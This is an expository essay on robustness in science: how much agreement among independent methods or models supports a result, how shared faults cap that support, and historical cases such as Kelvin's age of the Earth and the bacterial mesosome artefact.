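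Rival explanations can sometimes both be true. Molecules and a vital force might both move particles, but either alone would explain the motion. This complicates the proof, because ruling out the vital force also rules out the possibility that both are at work. Schupbach argues that support for the hypothesis H will still normally rise, because the earlier findings count for more once the rival can no longer explain them.

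Despite his examples, scientists still need screening-off to multiply likelihood ratios, but they can have good reason to run another trial without it.

### Models that agree

Schupbach meant his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments. Every model simplifies, so its result may come from the simplifications instead of from anything in the world. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested studying a problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all gave the same result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

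The standard example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Prey breed at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while the terms in xy represent predators eating prey. Over a full cycle, the average number of prey is γ/δ and the average number of predators is α/β. A poison that kills both species at rate k reduces α by k and increases γ by k, so the average number of prey rises to (γ + k)/δ and the average number of predators falls to (α − k)/β. Fishing has the same effect, which would explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

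The Lotka-Volterra model falsely assumes that prey cannot hide and that predators never get full. Modellers later dropped such assumptions one at a time and still got the result, now known as the Volterra principle. On Schupbach's account, each new model rules out a particular false assumption as the explanation for the result.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins in 1993. They argued that models that share a central assumption are not independent, because a result that follows from one is more likely to follow from another. They also pointed out that deriving a result again by solving another set of equations does not provide new evidence for it.

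Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, uses bathroom scales to explain how instruments differ from models. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them probably weighs 300 pounds, because otherwise several unrelated faults would have to produce the same number. A weight of 300 pounds would explain the agreement because it causes each reading. But when several models describe the fish in the Adriatic, the fish do not cause the models' equations to have a particular solution, so a fact about the fish cannot by itself explain why the models agree.

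### The world and the instrument

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brown's trials but denies that it fits many comparisons of models. She points out that even a scale shows 300 pounds both because the person weighs 300 pounds and because the scale works. Similarly, an event explains a news report only if the reporters did their job. So the hypothesis that explains why two models agree must include both that the result holds in the world and that the models are adequate for finding that out, not just right by chance.

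Harris then considers two climate models that represent clouds in incompatible ways. Both calculate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2°C. If a scientist thinks that at most one way of representing clouds can be adequate, the hypothesis that both models are adequate has a probability of zero. If she instead thinks that the difference between them is irrelevant to the result, she already expects them to agree, and no rival explanation leads her to expect disagreement. Either way, one of Schupbach's conditions fails. Harris says this is also true for a scientist who is unsure which view is right, because that scientist knows that one condition or another must fail.

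This last step is doubtful. An unsure scientist gives some probability to two views. One is that the first result depended on how that model represented clouds, and the other is that the clouds are irrelevant and both models are adequate. The second model's result helps the scientist decide between them. But even if the models' agreement shows that the difference in clouds is irrelevant, both models might share some other fault, so their agreement may be only weak evidence of how much the planet will warm.

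Harris argues that agreement among models can still be evidence. She imagines a detective questioning people in a room where exactly one person saw a murder and the rest can only guess. Matching answers are evidence here, even though they can't be explained by everyone having seen the murder. Suppose there are ten people and five equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and the others guess at random. If the first seven people all name the same suspect, there is a 70% chance that the witness is among them. If the witness is not, there is still a one-in-five chance that they have named the right person by luck, so the probability that the suspect is guilty is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%. Similarly, as more models agree, it may become more likely that at least one of them is adequate. But the detective knew that there was a witness in the room, and climate scientists would need a comparable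 reason to think that their collection includes an adequate model.

### Indirect support

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, accepts Orzack and Sober's point that deriving a result again adds no direct evidence for it. He argues that modellers learn which assumptions the result depends on. Suppose they derive a result R from a core assumption C and further assumptions A₁, A₂ and A₃, then derive it again after replacing A₁. They should become more confident that R depends on C, and stop thinking that it depends on A₁. Lehtinen calls this "non-empirical confirmation" because it strengthens the claim "if C, then R" without new observations.

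In a recent paper with Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober object that nobody can learn from a logical truth, because if R follows from certain assumptions, a perfect reasoner already knew that it did. Lehtinen replies that modellers are not perfect reasoners and often cannot tell what follows from their assumptions until they do the calculation. Lehtinen seems right, since otherwise there would be little point in running a climate model.

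Observations can support a forecast indirectly. Climate models produce both past temperatures, which scientists can check against records, and forecasts, which they cannot check this way. If both results persist when modellers change the treatment of clouds or ice, both probably depend on what the models have in common, including the effect of carbon dioxide. Records that match the modelled past temperatures then support these shared assumptions, and therefore the forecast. Lehtinen argues that both results have to be robust. If the forecast depended on a dubious treatment of clouds that did not affect the modelled past temperatures, the records would not support it. When modellers leave out the added carbon dioxide, they typically cannot reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which strengthens the evidence that the result depends on carbon dioxide.

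Lehtinen concedes that the gain is incremental and may never be very large. In the example above, both derivations used A₂, so R may depend on A₂ as well as C. Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, makes a similar concession to Harris's earlier paper. He says small gains do not require independence, but high confidence in a result requires modellers to deal with every false assumption.

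He also objects that Schupbach's discrimination condition makes the new result nearly certain in advance, so only trivial changes to a model could meet the condition. But the condition makes the result nearly certain only if H is true. A modeller who thinks H and its rival are equally likely will give the result about a 50% chance, and can learn a lot from it.

### Choosing the next method

A scientist who already has one result can use Schupbach's account to judge a second method before running it. She should name an explanation of the first result that would make it wrong, and ask what she would expect from the second method if that explanation were true. If she would expect the same result, the second method cannot rule out that explanation, however different its equipment is.

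Recounting the ridges on fossil corals, for example, could not show whether corals add one each day. Watching living corals grow might, because it could reveal that they add one every two days. The explanation to rule out may also concern the instrument, as with Harris's scales. Biologists looked at bacterial mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes. Using both could show that the microscope was not creating the mesosomes, but not whether the sample preparation was.

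## How much a shared error weakens agreement

The chance that several methods are all wrong falls quickly as their number grows, if they fail independently. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains this with the philosopher Charles Peirce's comparison of a chain and a cable. If an argument is a chain of m steps, each of which fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. A conclusion that depends on twenty steps, each 99% reliable, is therefore about 82% reliable. Peirce recommended building arguments like cables, from many separate fibres. Two independent twenty-step arguments for the same conclusion would both fail only about 3% of the time.

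Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume that methods are independent. Suppose that three methods each mislead 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three mislead together one time in a thousand. If there is also a 1% chance that somebody mixed up the samples beforehand, making all three go wrong, a joint error becomes about eleven times as likely.

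### A 5% chance of a common fault

Likelihood ratios show how much evidence a common fault destroys. Take again methods that each give a positive result with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so that three independent positive results have a ratio of 729. Now add a 5% chance of a common fault, such as a contaminated sample, that makes every method give a positive result whether or not the claim is true. The probability that n methods all give a positive result is then

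0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ if the claim is true

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ if the claim is false

and the likelihood ratio is the first of these divided by the second. For three methods it is 0.7426/0.05095, or about 14.6.

| Methods that agree | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 7.6 |

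The common fault barely changes the likelihood ratio for one method, but it cuts the ratio for three by 98%. It also limits how high the ratio can go, however many methods agree. Let c be the probability of the common fault. If the claim is false, the methods will still agree on it whenever the fault occurs, so the probability of agreement is at least c. If the claim is true, the probability of agreement is at most 1. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/c, which is 20 here. A ratio of 20 would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to about 95%, but from 1% to only about 17%.

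Once a few methods agree, a scientist gains more by making the shared fault less likely than by adding another method. Halving the fault's probability to 2.5%, perhaps by preparing the sample more carefully, would raise the ratio for three methods from 14.6 to about 28. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness instead would lower the ratio to 13.4.

The ratio falls because imperfect methods should sometimes miss a true claim. Four working methods will all detect one only 66% of the time, and ten will do so only 35% of the time. The common fault produces a positive result every time, so each further positive makes it a better explanation of the results. If the claim starts at 50%, the probability that the fault has occurred rises from 5% to 13% after three positive results, 23% after ten and 95% after fifty. By then the agreement is almost no evidence for the claim. If working methods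 never missed a true claim, the ratio would be 19.6 after three methods and would keep rising towards 20.

One negative result can therefore make the evidence stronger. If three methods give a positive result and a fourth does not, the common fault cannot have occurred, because it would have made all four positive. The likelihood ratio is then (0.9³ × 0.1)/(0.1³ × 0.9), or 81, about six times the ratio for four positive results. If the fault could affect only three of the methods, the negative result would not rule it out.

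### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the same effect for several cases, beginning with an imaginary Roman pot dug up in Britain. Archaeologists want to know whether it was made in Britain or Italy, and start by treating the two as equally likely. A laboratory test detects a trace element found in British clay, but gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Also, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made.

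On these figures, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests, then falls to about 62% after twenty and eventually returns to 50%. A British pot from an ordinary workshop would test positive twenty times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, while a pot with the added element would do so about 12% of the time. So although pots with the added element are rare, a pot that tests positive twenty times in a row is probably one of them.

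The decline need not end at 50%. If 80% of the pots with the added element were British, the probability would settle at 80%. If the test still worked on these pots, but less well, the probability would dip and then climb back towards 100% as results accumulated. A shared fault permanently limits the probability only if, when the fault is present, the results don't depend on the truth at all.

Gunn and colleagues then consider witnesses who identify a suspect in a police line-up. They take their error rates from an experiment in which 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six had about a 13% chance of being chosen. The shared error is a biased line-up, such as one where only the suspect fits the description. Each witness then chooses the suspect 90% of the time.

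If 1% of line-ups are biased in this way and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. In the model, a bias affects every witness, though in practice the police might run the line-up properly for some of them. But Gunn and colleagues suspect that biased line-ups are more common than 1%.

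They also use the model to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and at least 13 had to vote to condemn, but if all 23 did so, the court acquitted the defendant. Suppose that 1% of trials are biased, that each judge in a biased trial votes to condemn with probability 0.95, and that judges in other trials are about as accurate as modern juries. Then a defendant condemned by 18 judges is almost certainly guilty, while one condemned by all 23 has only about a 59% chance of being guilty. The rule prevents only the worst case, since a defendant condemned by 22 judges is still convicted with about a 79% chance of being guilty. The judges also talked to one another, so their votes were not independent even in a fair trial. The Talmud's stated reason for the rule is that the court must wait until the next day in case someone finds a new point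 for the defence, so the rule may have had nothing to do with biased trials.

In one case from computer security, the ratio reaches its ceiling without falling. Many encryption systems need large prime numbers, which are often checked with the Rabin–Miller test. A prime always passes. A number that is not prime fails each round with probability at least 3/4, so it passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds this is 2⁻¹²⁸, a common standard for security. But a cosmic ray can flip a single bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every odd number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ if the program stays in memory for a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times as large as 2⁻¹²⁸. Further testing therefore hardly helps beyond about 21 rounds. Memory that corrects its own errors helps because it makes the shared fault less likely.

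### Random and systematic faults

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things equal. The common-fault example seems to support this, since agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they share a fault. But philosophers using probabilistic models have found exceptions to the thesis. Whether an exception arises depends partly on how unreliable sources, such as instruments, research teams or witnesses, go wrong.

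Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or random. A random source gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. They prove that a second positive report from the same source always adds support for the hypothesis, and sometimes adds more than a positive report from a second, independent source would.

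Suppose that r and a are both 0.2. A single source gives two positive reports with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the source must be random, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032. The likelihood ratio is 7.25. Two independent sources each give a positive report with probability 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.16 if it is false, so their combined ratio is (0.36/0.16)², or about 5.1. The single source provides stronger evidence because a random source would seldom give two positive reports. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, the two reports raise the probability that the source is reliable from 20% to about 76%. This advantage disappears if sources are more trustworthy at the start. When r and a are both 0.5, the single source has a ratio of 5 and the independent sources have a ratio of 9. In general, independent sources give the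 higher ratio when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 0.5.

François Claveau doubts that scientific sources often fail at random. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), he imagines an economist who uses a computer to calculate the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, then runs the same command again. The correlation may be a poor guide to whether benefits cause unemployment, perhaps because something else affects both. But the computer will return the same number either way, so the second result adds nothing. On Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, an unreliable calculation would eventually give a different answer.

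Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source has a fixed bias, so its reports are either always positive or always negative. The following likelihood ratios for two positive reports use the same numbers as before, with a 20% chance that an unreliable source is biased towards positive reports.

| When a source is unreliable, it | Same source twice | Two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| answers at random | 7.25 | 5.1 |
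| always gives the same answer | 2.25 | 5.1 |

If each source's bias is fixed, two independent sources always confirm a theory more strongly than one source used twice. The assumption of fixed biases seems closer to most scientific practice, since repeating a measurement is a good way to find random errors but reproduces systematic ones. Bovens and Hartmann's model may still suit a detector that fires at random, or a witness who makes things up inconsistently.

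### Two sources and two consequences

Scientists often test a hypothesis through its consequences, so two pieces of evidence can also differ in which consequence they test. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider the four combinations of one source or two with one consequence or two.

For example, suppose that a disease sometimes produces either of two chemical markers in the blood. Doctors can test for the same marker twice or for both markers, and can use one laboratory or two. Let p be the probability that a marker is present if the patient has the disease, and q the probability that it is present if the patient does not. The two markers are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. Each laboratory is reliable with probability r. With probability b it is biased towards positive reports, and otherwise it is biased towards negative ones. The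 likelihood ratios for two positive reports are:

| | Same laboratory | Independent laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Same marker | (pr + b)/(qr + b) | (pr² + 2prb + b²)/(qr² + 2qrb + b²) |
| Different markers | (p²r + b)/(q²r + b) | (pr + b)²/(qr + b)² |

A single laboratory that tests for both markers can give two positive reports in two ways. It may be reliable and both markers present, which has probability p²r if the patient has the disease and q²r if not. Or it may be biased towards positive reports, which has probability b whether or not the patient has the disease.

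Claveau and Grenier give an example with a prior probability of 0.5, a reliability of 0.75, a sensitivity p of 0.33 and a false-positive rate q of 0.01. An unreliable source has a 33% chance of being biased towards positive reports, so the probability b that a source is both unreliable and biased in this way is 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.08. If one laboratory gives two positive reports on the same marker, the likelihood ratio is 0.33/0.09, or about 3.7, and the probability of disease is 0.79. Positive reports from that laboratory on two different markers are more varied evidence, but they confirm the hypothesis less, with a ratio of about 2 and a probability of 0.67.

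This happens because a positive report on a second marker makes it more likely that the laboratory is biased. After one positive report, the probability that the laboratory is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08 to 0.39. Repeating the test for the same marker leaves it at 0.39, because in this model the laboratory is bound to give the same answer again, so the figure of 0.79 comes from the first test alone. Even a patient with the disease will have both markers only about 11% of the time, so a positive report on the second marker is easier to explain if the laboratory always gives positive reports. The probability of this bias rises to 0.67, and the support for the diagnosis falls, as the support did when the archaeologists tested the pot too many times.

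The example is a counterexample to a thesis about how strongly two positive reports confirm a hypothesis, and it gives doctors no reason to repeat the first test instead of testing for the second marker. After the first positive report, there is about a 41% chance that the second marker will come back negative. A negative report would rule out a laboratory that always gives positive reports, and it would raise the probability of disease to about 96%, since the first marker is very rare in healthy people. A positive report would lower the probability to 67%. Repeating the first test would leave it at 79%.

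In this example, using a second laboratory makes a much larger difference than using a second marker. With independent laboratories, two positive reports give a probability of about 94% if they test the same marker and 93% if they test different ones. Claveau and Grenier prove that in their model, all else being equal, independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than a shared source. Testing different consequences of the hypothesis doesn't always confirm it more strongly than testing the same one, even with independent sources. In another of their examples, where sources are 50% reliable and p is 0.25, two sources raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.85 if they report on the same consequence, but to 0.79 if they report on different ones.

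Claveau and Grenier searched the whole range of values that p, q, the reliability and the direction of bias could take to find out how common these reversals are. Testing a single consequence gave stronger confirmation in 28% of the range when the reports shared a source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. These percentages don't estimate how often scientists will meet a reversal, because some combinations of values are much more common in practice than others. A reversal can occur only if p is less than 1 − q, which means the consequence is better at ruling out false positives than at detecting the hypothesis when it is true. This situation is ordinary, and Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which more tests fit this description than the opposite one. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

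### Partial independence

Real sources are usually only partly independent. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. A second collaboration, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos from CERN but a different detector. As Claveau points out, a problem with the beam could have misled both groups, but the actual cause, a defect in OPERA's detector, could not have misled ICARUS.

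Claveau tried to represent such cases with a scale running from completely shared to completely independent sources. He found that making the sources slightly more independent could weaken confirmation, but only if they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. When Claveau and Grenier added different consequences to the model, they found that this could happen however reliable the sources were.

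Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that the scale itself is faulty. Suppose two sources are each 2.5% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable source is 90% likely to be biased towards positive reports. One-fifth of the way along the scale, the probability that one source is reliable and the other has a positive bias is then about −0.03%, which is impossible. Landes proposes a simpler scale, on which the probabilities for sources that are 30% independent are a weighted average of those for shared sources (70%) and independent sources (30%). On this scale, the probability of agreement changes linearly with independence, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so the likelihood ratio between the two cases either rises all the way or falls all the way. If agreement is stronger evidence when sources are independent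 than when they are shared, it is therefore also stronger when they are partly independent.

This seems a good reason to discount the exceptions that depend on Claveau's scale. It does not affect the two-marker example, which involves no intermediate degrees of independence because the laboratory is the same and the markers are completely independent. Landes accepts that the thesis is not "vindicated", because he doesn't dispute the exceptions that arise without the scale.

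A separate reply concerns how sources behave. Bovens and Hartmann and Claveau all assume that a reliable source never makes mistakes and that an unreliable one's reports are unrelated to the truth. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, assume that reliable sources make occasional random errors, and that biased sources give too many positive reports but still partly respond to the truth. They point out that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of positive reports from one source is never too good to be true. With r and a at 0.2, ten such reports would have a likelihood ratio of more than two million, even though a jammed instrument could produce the same run. In Osimani and Landes's model, a long run can make it more likely that the source is biased, because a reliable source should occasionally have missed the effect.

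The variety-of-evidence thesis still has exceptions in Osimani and Landes's model, but for nearly the opposite reason. Repeated positive reports suggest that the source is reliable in Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions, but that it is biased in Osimani and Landes's. The suggestion of bias helps the hypothesis because, in these cases, a positive report is stronger evidence if it comes from a biased source.

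In one example, a reliable study of a new drug has a 95% chance of reporting that the drug works if it does and a 20% chance if it does not, so the ratio of its false-positive rate to its true-positive rate is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A study biased by its sponsor always reports that the drug works if it does. Osimani and Landes show that repeating the same kind of study confirms more strongly than varying it only if the biased study's false-positive rate is below about 21%. This threshold does not depend on how likely a study is to be biased. But a study counts as biased only if its false-positive rate is above 20%, so repetition confirms more strongly only between 20% and 21%. Even then the difference is small. If the rate is 20.5% and each study has a 50% chance of being biased, both designs have a likelihood ratio of about 23.2.

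Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased. For example, if the sponsored study had a false-positive rate of 50%, two positive reports would have a ratio of about 7.8 if they came from independent sources and 6.6 if they came from the same source. At 90%, the ratios would be about 3.1 and 2.2.

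## How methods can agree on a false result

Even a small chance of a shared fault limits how much agreement can prove. Scientists rarely have a figure for that chance, so to judge it they need to know how methods come to share faults. The methods may rely on the same false assumption or on samples spoiled by the same preparation. One method may have been calibrated against another. Experimenters may adjust their results towards the value they expect, or report only the analyses that agree.

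### Five sources of false agreement

In his oil-drop experiment of 1912, Robert Millikan calculated the charge of the electron from the motion of tiny oil drops in air, using a borrowed value for the air's viscosity. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) report in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, that this value was faulty. It
made his result wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, which was discovered fifteen years later. The calculated charge depends on the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a 0.4% error in the viscosity is enough to cause this. Timing more drops would not have exposed the mistake, and a second laboratory with its own apparatus would have repeated it if it had used the same viscosity.

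Methods can also agree on a false result when they use the same sample or samples prepared in the same way. A contaminated blood sample will mislead every laboratory that tests part of it, and a faulty way of preparing samples led biologists to believe that bacteria contained a structure called the mesosome.

Two methods can agree on a false result if one was calibrated against the other. If a hospital sets a new blood-sugar meter to match an old one that reads 10% too high, the new one will also read 10% too high. When both then give the same figure for a patient, this suggests that neither has drifted since calibration, but it is no evidence that the figure is right.

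Experimenters can adjust results towards an expected value without being dishonest. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, but the accepted value is 94. A physicist builds an apparatus with two hidden faults, one that adds 4 to each reading and one that subtracts 6, so it reads 98. This looks too high, so she searches for something that raises the reading, finds the first fault and removes it. The apparatus now reads 94, which matches the accepted value, and she publishes. She corrected a real fault, but her result went from 2 below the true value to 6 below it.

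Selective reporting can also happen in good faith. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) describes researchers who are so convinced of a hypothesis that they blame contrary data on a mistake and keep testing until they get a positive result. Suppose two teams use different methods, and any one analysis has an 80% chance of a positive result if a claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If each team runs one analysis, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 0.8²/0.05², or 256. Now suppose each team tries ten versions of its analysis and reports only a positive one. If the versions err independently, each team has a 40% chance of finding a positive result for a false claim. Both will find one 16% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 6. Real versions of an analysis usually have a lot in common, so the ratio would often fall less.

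### Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun

In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used two different calculations to estimate the ages of the Earth and the Sun. The estimates seemed to agree, but both were far too low.

He assumed that the Earth had solidified at a uniformly high temperature and then cooled from the outside. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. Let T be the difference between the starting temperature and that of the surface, G the present rise in temperature per unit of depth, and κ the rate at which heat diffuses through rock. The time since the Earth solidified is then

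t = T²/(πκG²)

Kelvin took T to be about 3,900°C, from experiments on melting rock, and G to be about 36°C per kilometre. With a κ of 37 square metres a year, which is typical for rock, these values give an age of about 100 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he put the age between 24 million and 400 million years.

Kelvin calculated how much energy gravity had released as the Sun's matter fell together, which was the only plausible source of the Sun's energy known at the time. This could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The geologists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, writing in American Scientist (2007), say that the agreement between his estimates for the Sun and the Earth undoubtedly strengthened Kelvin's confidence. He later lowered his figure for the Earth to about 20 million years, but the Earth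 is about 4.5 billion years old.

Both calculations relied on the conservation of energy, which was correct. Kelvin's other assumptions were these:

| Assumption | Used for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| There is no undiscovered source of energy | Earth and Sun | False, but it matters mainly for the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion |
| The Earth's interior is rigid | Earth | False over long periods, because the mantle flows |
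| Heat moves through the Earth equally well at every depth | Earth | False, because the flowing mantle carries heat faster than solid rock conducts it |

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would have been almost the same if he had included radioactive heat, although people often attribute his error to not knowing about radioactivity. Radioactive elements produce about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but they are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, about 5% of the mantle's volume.

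John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, published the real objection in 1895, before anyone knew that radioactivity produced heat. If only a thin outer layer is solid and the rock beneath it flows, the flow keeps bringing up heat from far below. The steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface then lasts much longer than it would if the whole Earth were solid. With a solid layer 50 kilometres thick, Perry's model fitted the measured temperatures for any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

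Kelvin was not persuaded. In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he attacked a different suggestion of Perry's, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. He also had evidence from tides in the solid Earth that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as stiff as steel. But tides rise and fall within hours, and Perry replied that rock might still flow over a billion years. He alluded to one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets placed on a layer of shoemaker's wax sank through it within a year.

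Kelvin's two calculations therefore shared a false assumption, but correcting it would have fixed only the figure for the Sun, because the two figures were too low for largely separate reasons. Their agreement was loose, which makes it less of a coincidence. The Sun's figure was an upper limit, so it would have been consistent with any age for the Earth below 100 million years.

### The mesosome

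In 1960 Philip Fitz-James coined the name "mesosome" for a membranous body that electron microscopes showed in the middle of a bacterium. Electron microscopes require a vacuum, so biologists had to prepare the cells first. They usually fixed them with the chemical osmium tetroxide, then embedded them and cut them into very thin slices. Biologists soon proposed functions for mesosomes. Woutera van Iterson supposed that they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. Antoinette Ryter's work led to a model in which mesosomes attached DNA to the cell membrane and divided in two to separate the copies of the DNA.

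A second technique, in which biologists froze a cell, broke it open and made a metal replica of the exposed surface, at first seemed to confirm that mesosomes existed. In *Structural Features of Mesosomes* (1968), Nanne Nanninga used a version of this technique to describe how the envelope of a mesosome differed from the cell membrane. But in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023), he recalls that he eventually changed his mind. Mesosomes did not appear in frozen and fractured cells of *Bacillus subtilis* unless he had first fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide. The species, the freezing and the microscope were the same in both cases, so the fixative was probably producing the mesosomes.

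Nanninga met disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility" when he presented this at conferences, and he softened his published conclusion to a warning that "some care is needed". In 1983 Jacques Dubochet and colleagues confirmed in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* that mesosomes were artefacts that appeared in large numbers during osmium fixation.

Philosophers disagree about how the microscopists reached this conclusion. Nicolas Rasmussen thinks the episode counts against robustness as a test of what is real. According to Culp (1994), he argues that microscopists used a variety of preparation techniques for 15 years and took the results as evidence for mesosomes, then decided that the same techniques had produced the mesosomes. Culp replies in *Defending Robustness* that, on a more complete reading of the research, the more robust body of data ultimately did not support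 the mesosome. She thinks microscopists used robustness to identify the artefact, and were right to do so.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects this reading. He thinks the microscopists asked which process was reliable, and trusted fixation until experiments showed that the fixatives damaged membranes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), Hudson adds that microscopists who had relied on robustness would never have believed in mesosomes. Marcel Weber describes what happened more simply, as an ordinary experiment showing that the fixative caused the mesosomes.

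One problem with Culp's reading is that nobody has found a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of data is more robust. But Hudson's reading leaves out how the microscopists came to distrust fixation. They did so partly because cells prepared without it looked different, so varying the method did teach them something. It helped because they changed the step that was causing the error, and no other change to the preparation could have ruled out that error.

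The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a different kind of test, isolating the structure from the cell. Biologists can extract mitochondria more or less intact, normally with a centrifuge, but they never managed to isolate a mesosome.

### Drifting constants

Sometimes a group of measurements agrees, later ones settle on a different value, and nobody finds out why. One example is the number describing how far certain particle decays violate CP invariance, a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Henrion and Fischhoff report that six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate ones consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the difference. Random errors that followed a bell curve would produce a gap that large about once in 400 billion times.

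The experimenters may have stopped looking for faults once they got close to the published value, like the imaginary physicist whose apparatus read 94. Results would then cluster around an early mistake until someone reported a different value, after which they would jump or drift slowly away. But a shared input, like Millikan's figure for viscosity, could produce the same pattern, and the numbers alone do not show which happened.

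Physicists have also tended to understate their errors. Youden writes in *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by many times the error either had estimated. The laboratories often estimated their errors from repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions, which do not reveal systematic errors.

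Combining results does not remove the problem. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) describes how the American physicist Raymond Birge began in 1929 to collect the best measurements of the physical constants and adjust them into a consistent set. His 1941 value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres a second, with a stated error of 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error. Grégis asks whether physicists should prefer safety to precision when they state their uncertainties. Wider margins are more likely to include the true value, but they also make it easier for two results to agree, so the agreement is weaker evidence.

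### When methods disagree

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in 2009 that different methods often give different answers, in which case robustness is no help. When they do agree, he added, it is hard to tell whether they are independent. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gives an example of methods that disagree. One small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%. Ten large case-control studies, which compare the past treatment of patients who died and patients who did not, find that it increases the risk by 1%. Many researchers consider randomised trials more reliable, but Stegenga thinks it would plainly be wrong to ignore the ten case-control studies.

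It is much less clear how much weight they should get. A common method is to weight each result by 1/s², where s is its standard error. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 1.5 percentage points for the trial and 0.5 for each of the other studies. The weighted average is then an increase in risk of about 1 point. But doctors may have given the drug mostly to sicker patients, or mostly to healthier ones, which would bias all ten studies in the same direction. If we allow for an unknown shared bias with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average becomes a reduction of about 1.4 points. So whether the drug seems to kill or save patients depends on how large a bias we think is plausible, which the formula does not determine.

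Stegenga may overstate how often methods conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he does not discuss Culp's example of DNA sequencing, where techniques based on different chemistry and theoretical assumptions often agree. The frequency of conflict probably varies greatly between fields.

Conflict between methods can also help scientists find a false assumption. Geologists needed far more time than Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age allowed. Perry thought it hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's calculation, so he examined the assumptions instead and arrived at the idea that the mantle flows. England, Molnar and Richter think other scientists might have accepted continental drift decades earlier if they had taken this idea seriously.

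Geophysicists now apply Kelvin's model of cooling to the ocean floor, which forms at hot ridges and cools as it moves outward. Near the ridges, the temperature rises less steeply with depth than the model predicts, because seawater circulates through the young rock and carries heat away. Geophysicists use the size of this discrepancy to estimate how much water flows through the ridges.

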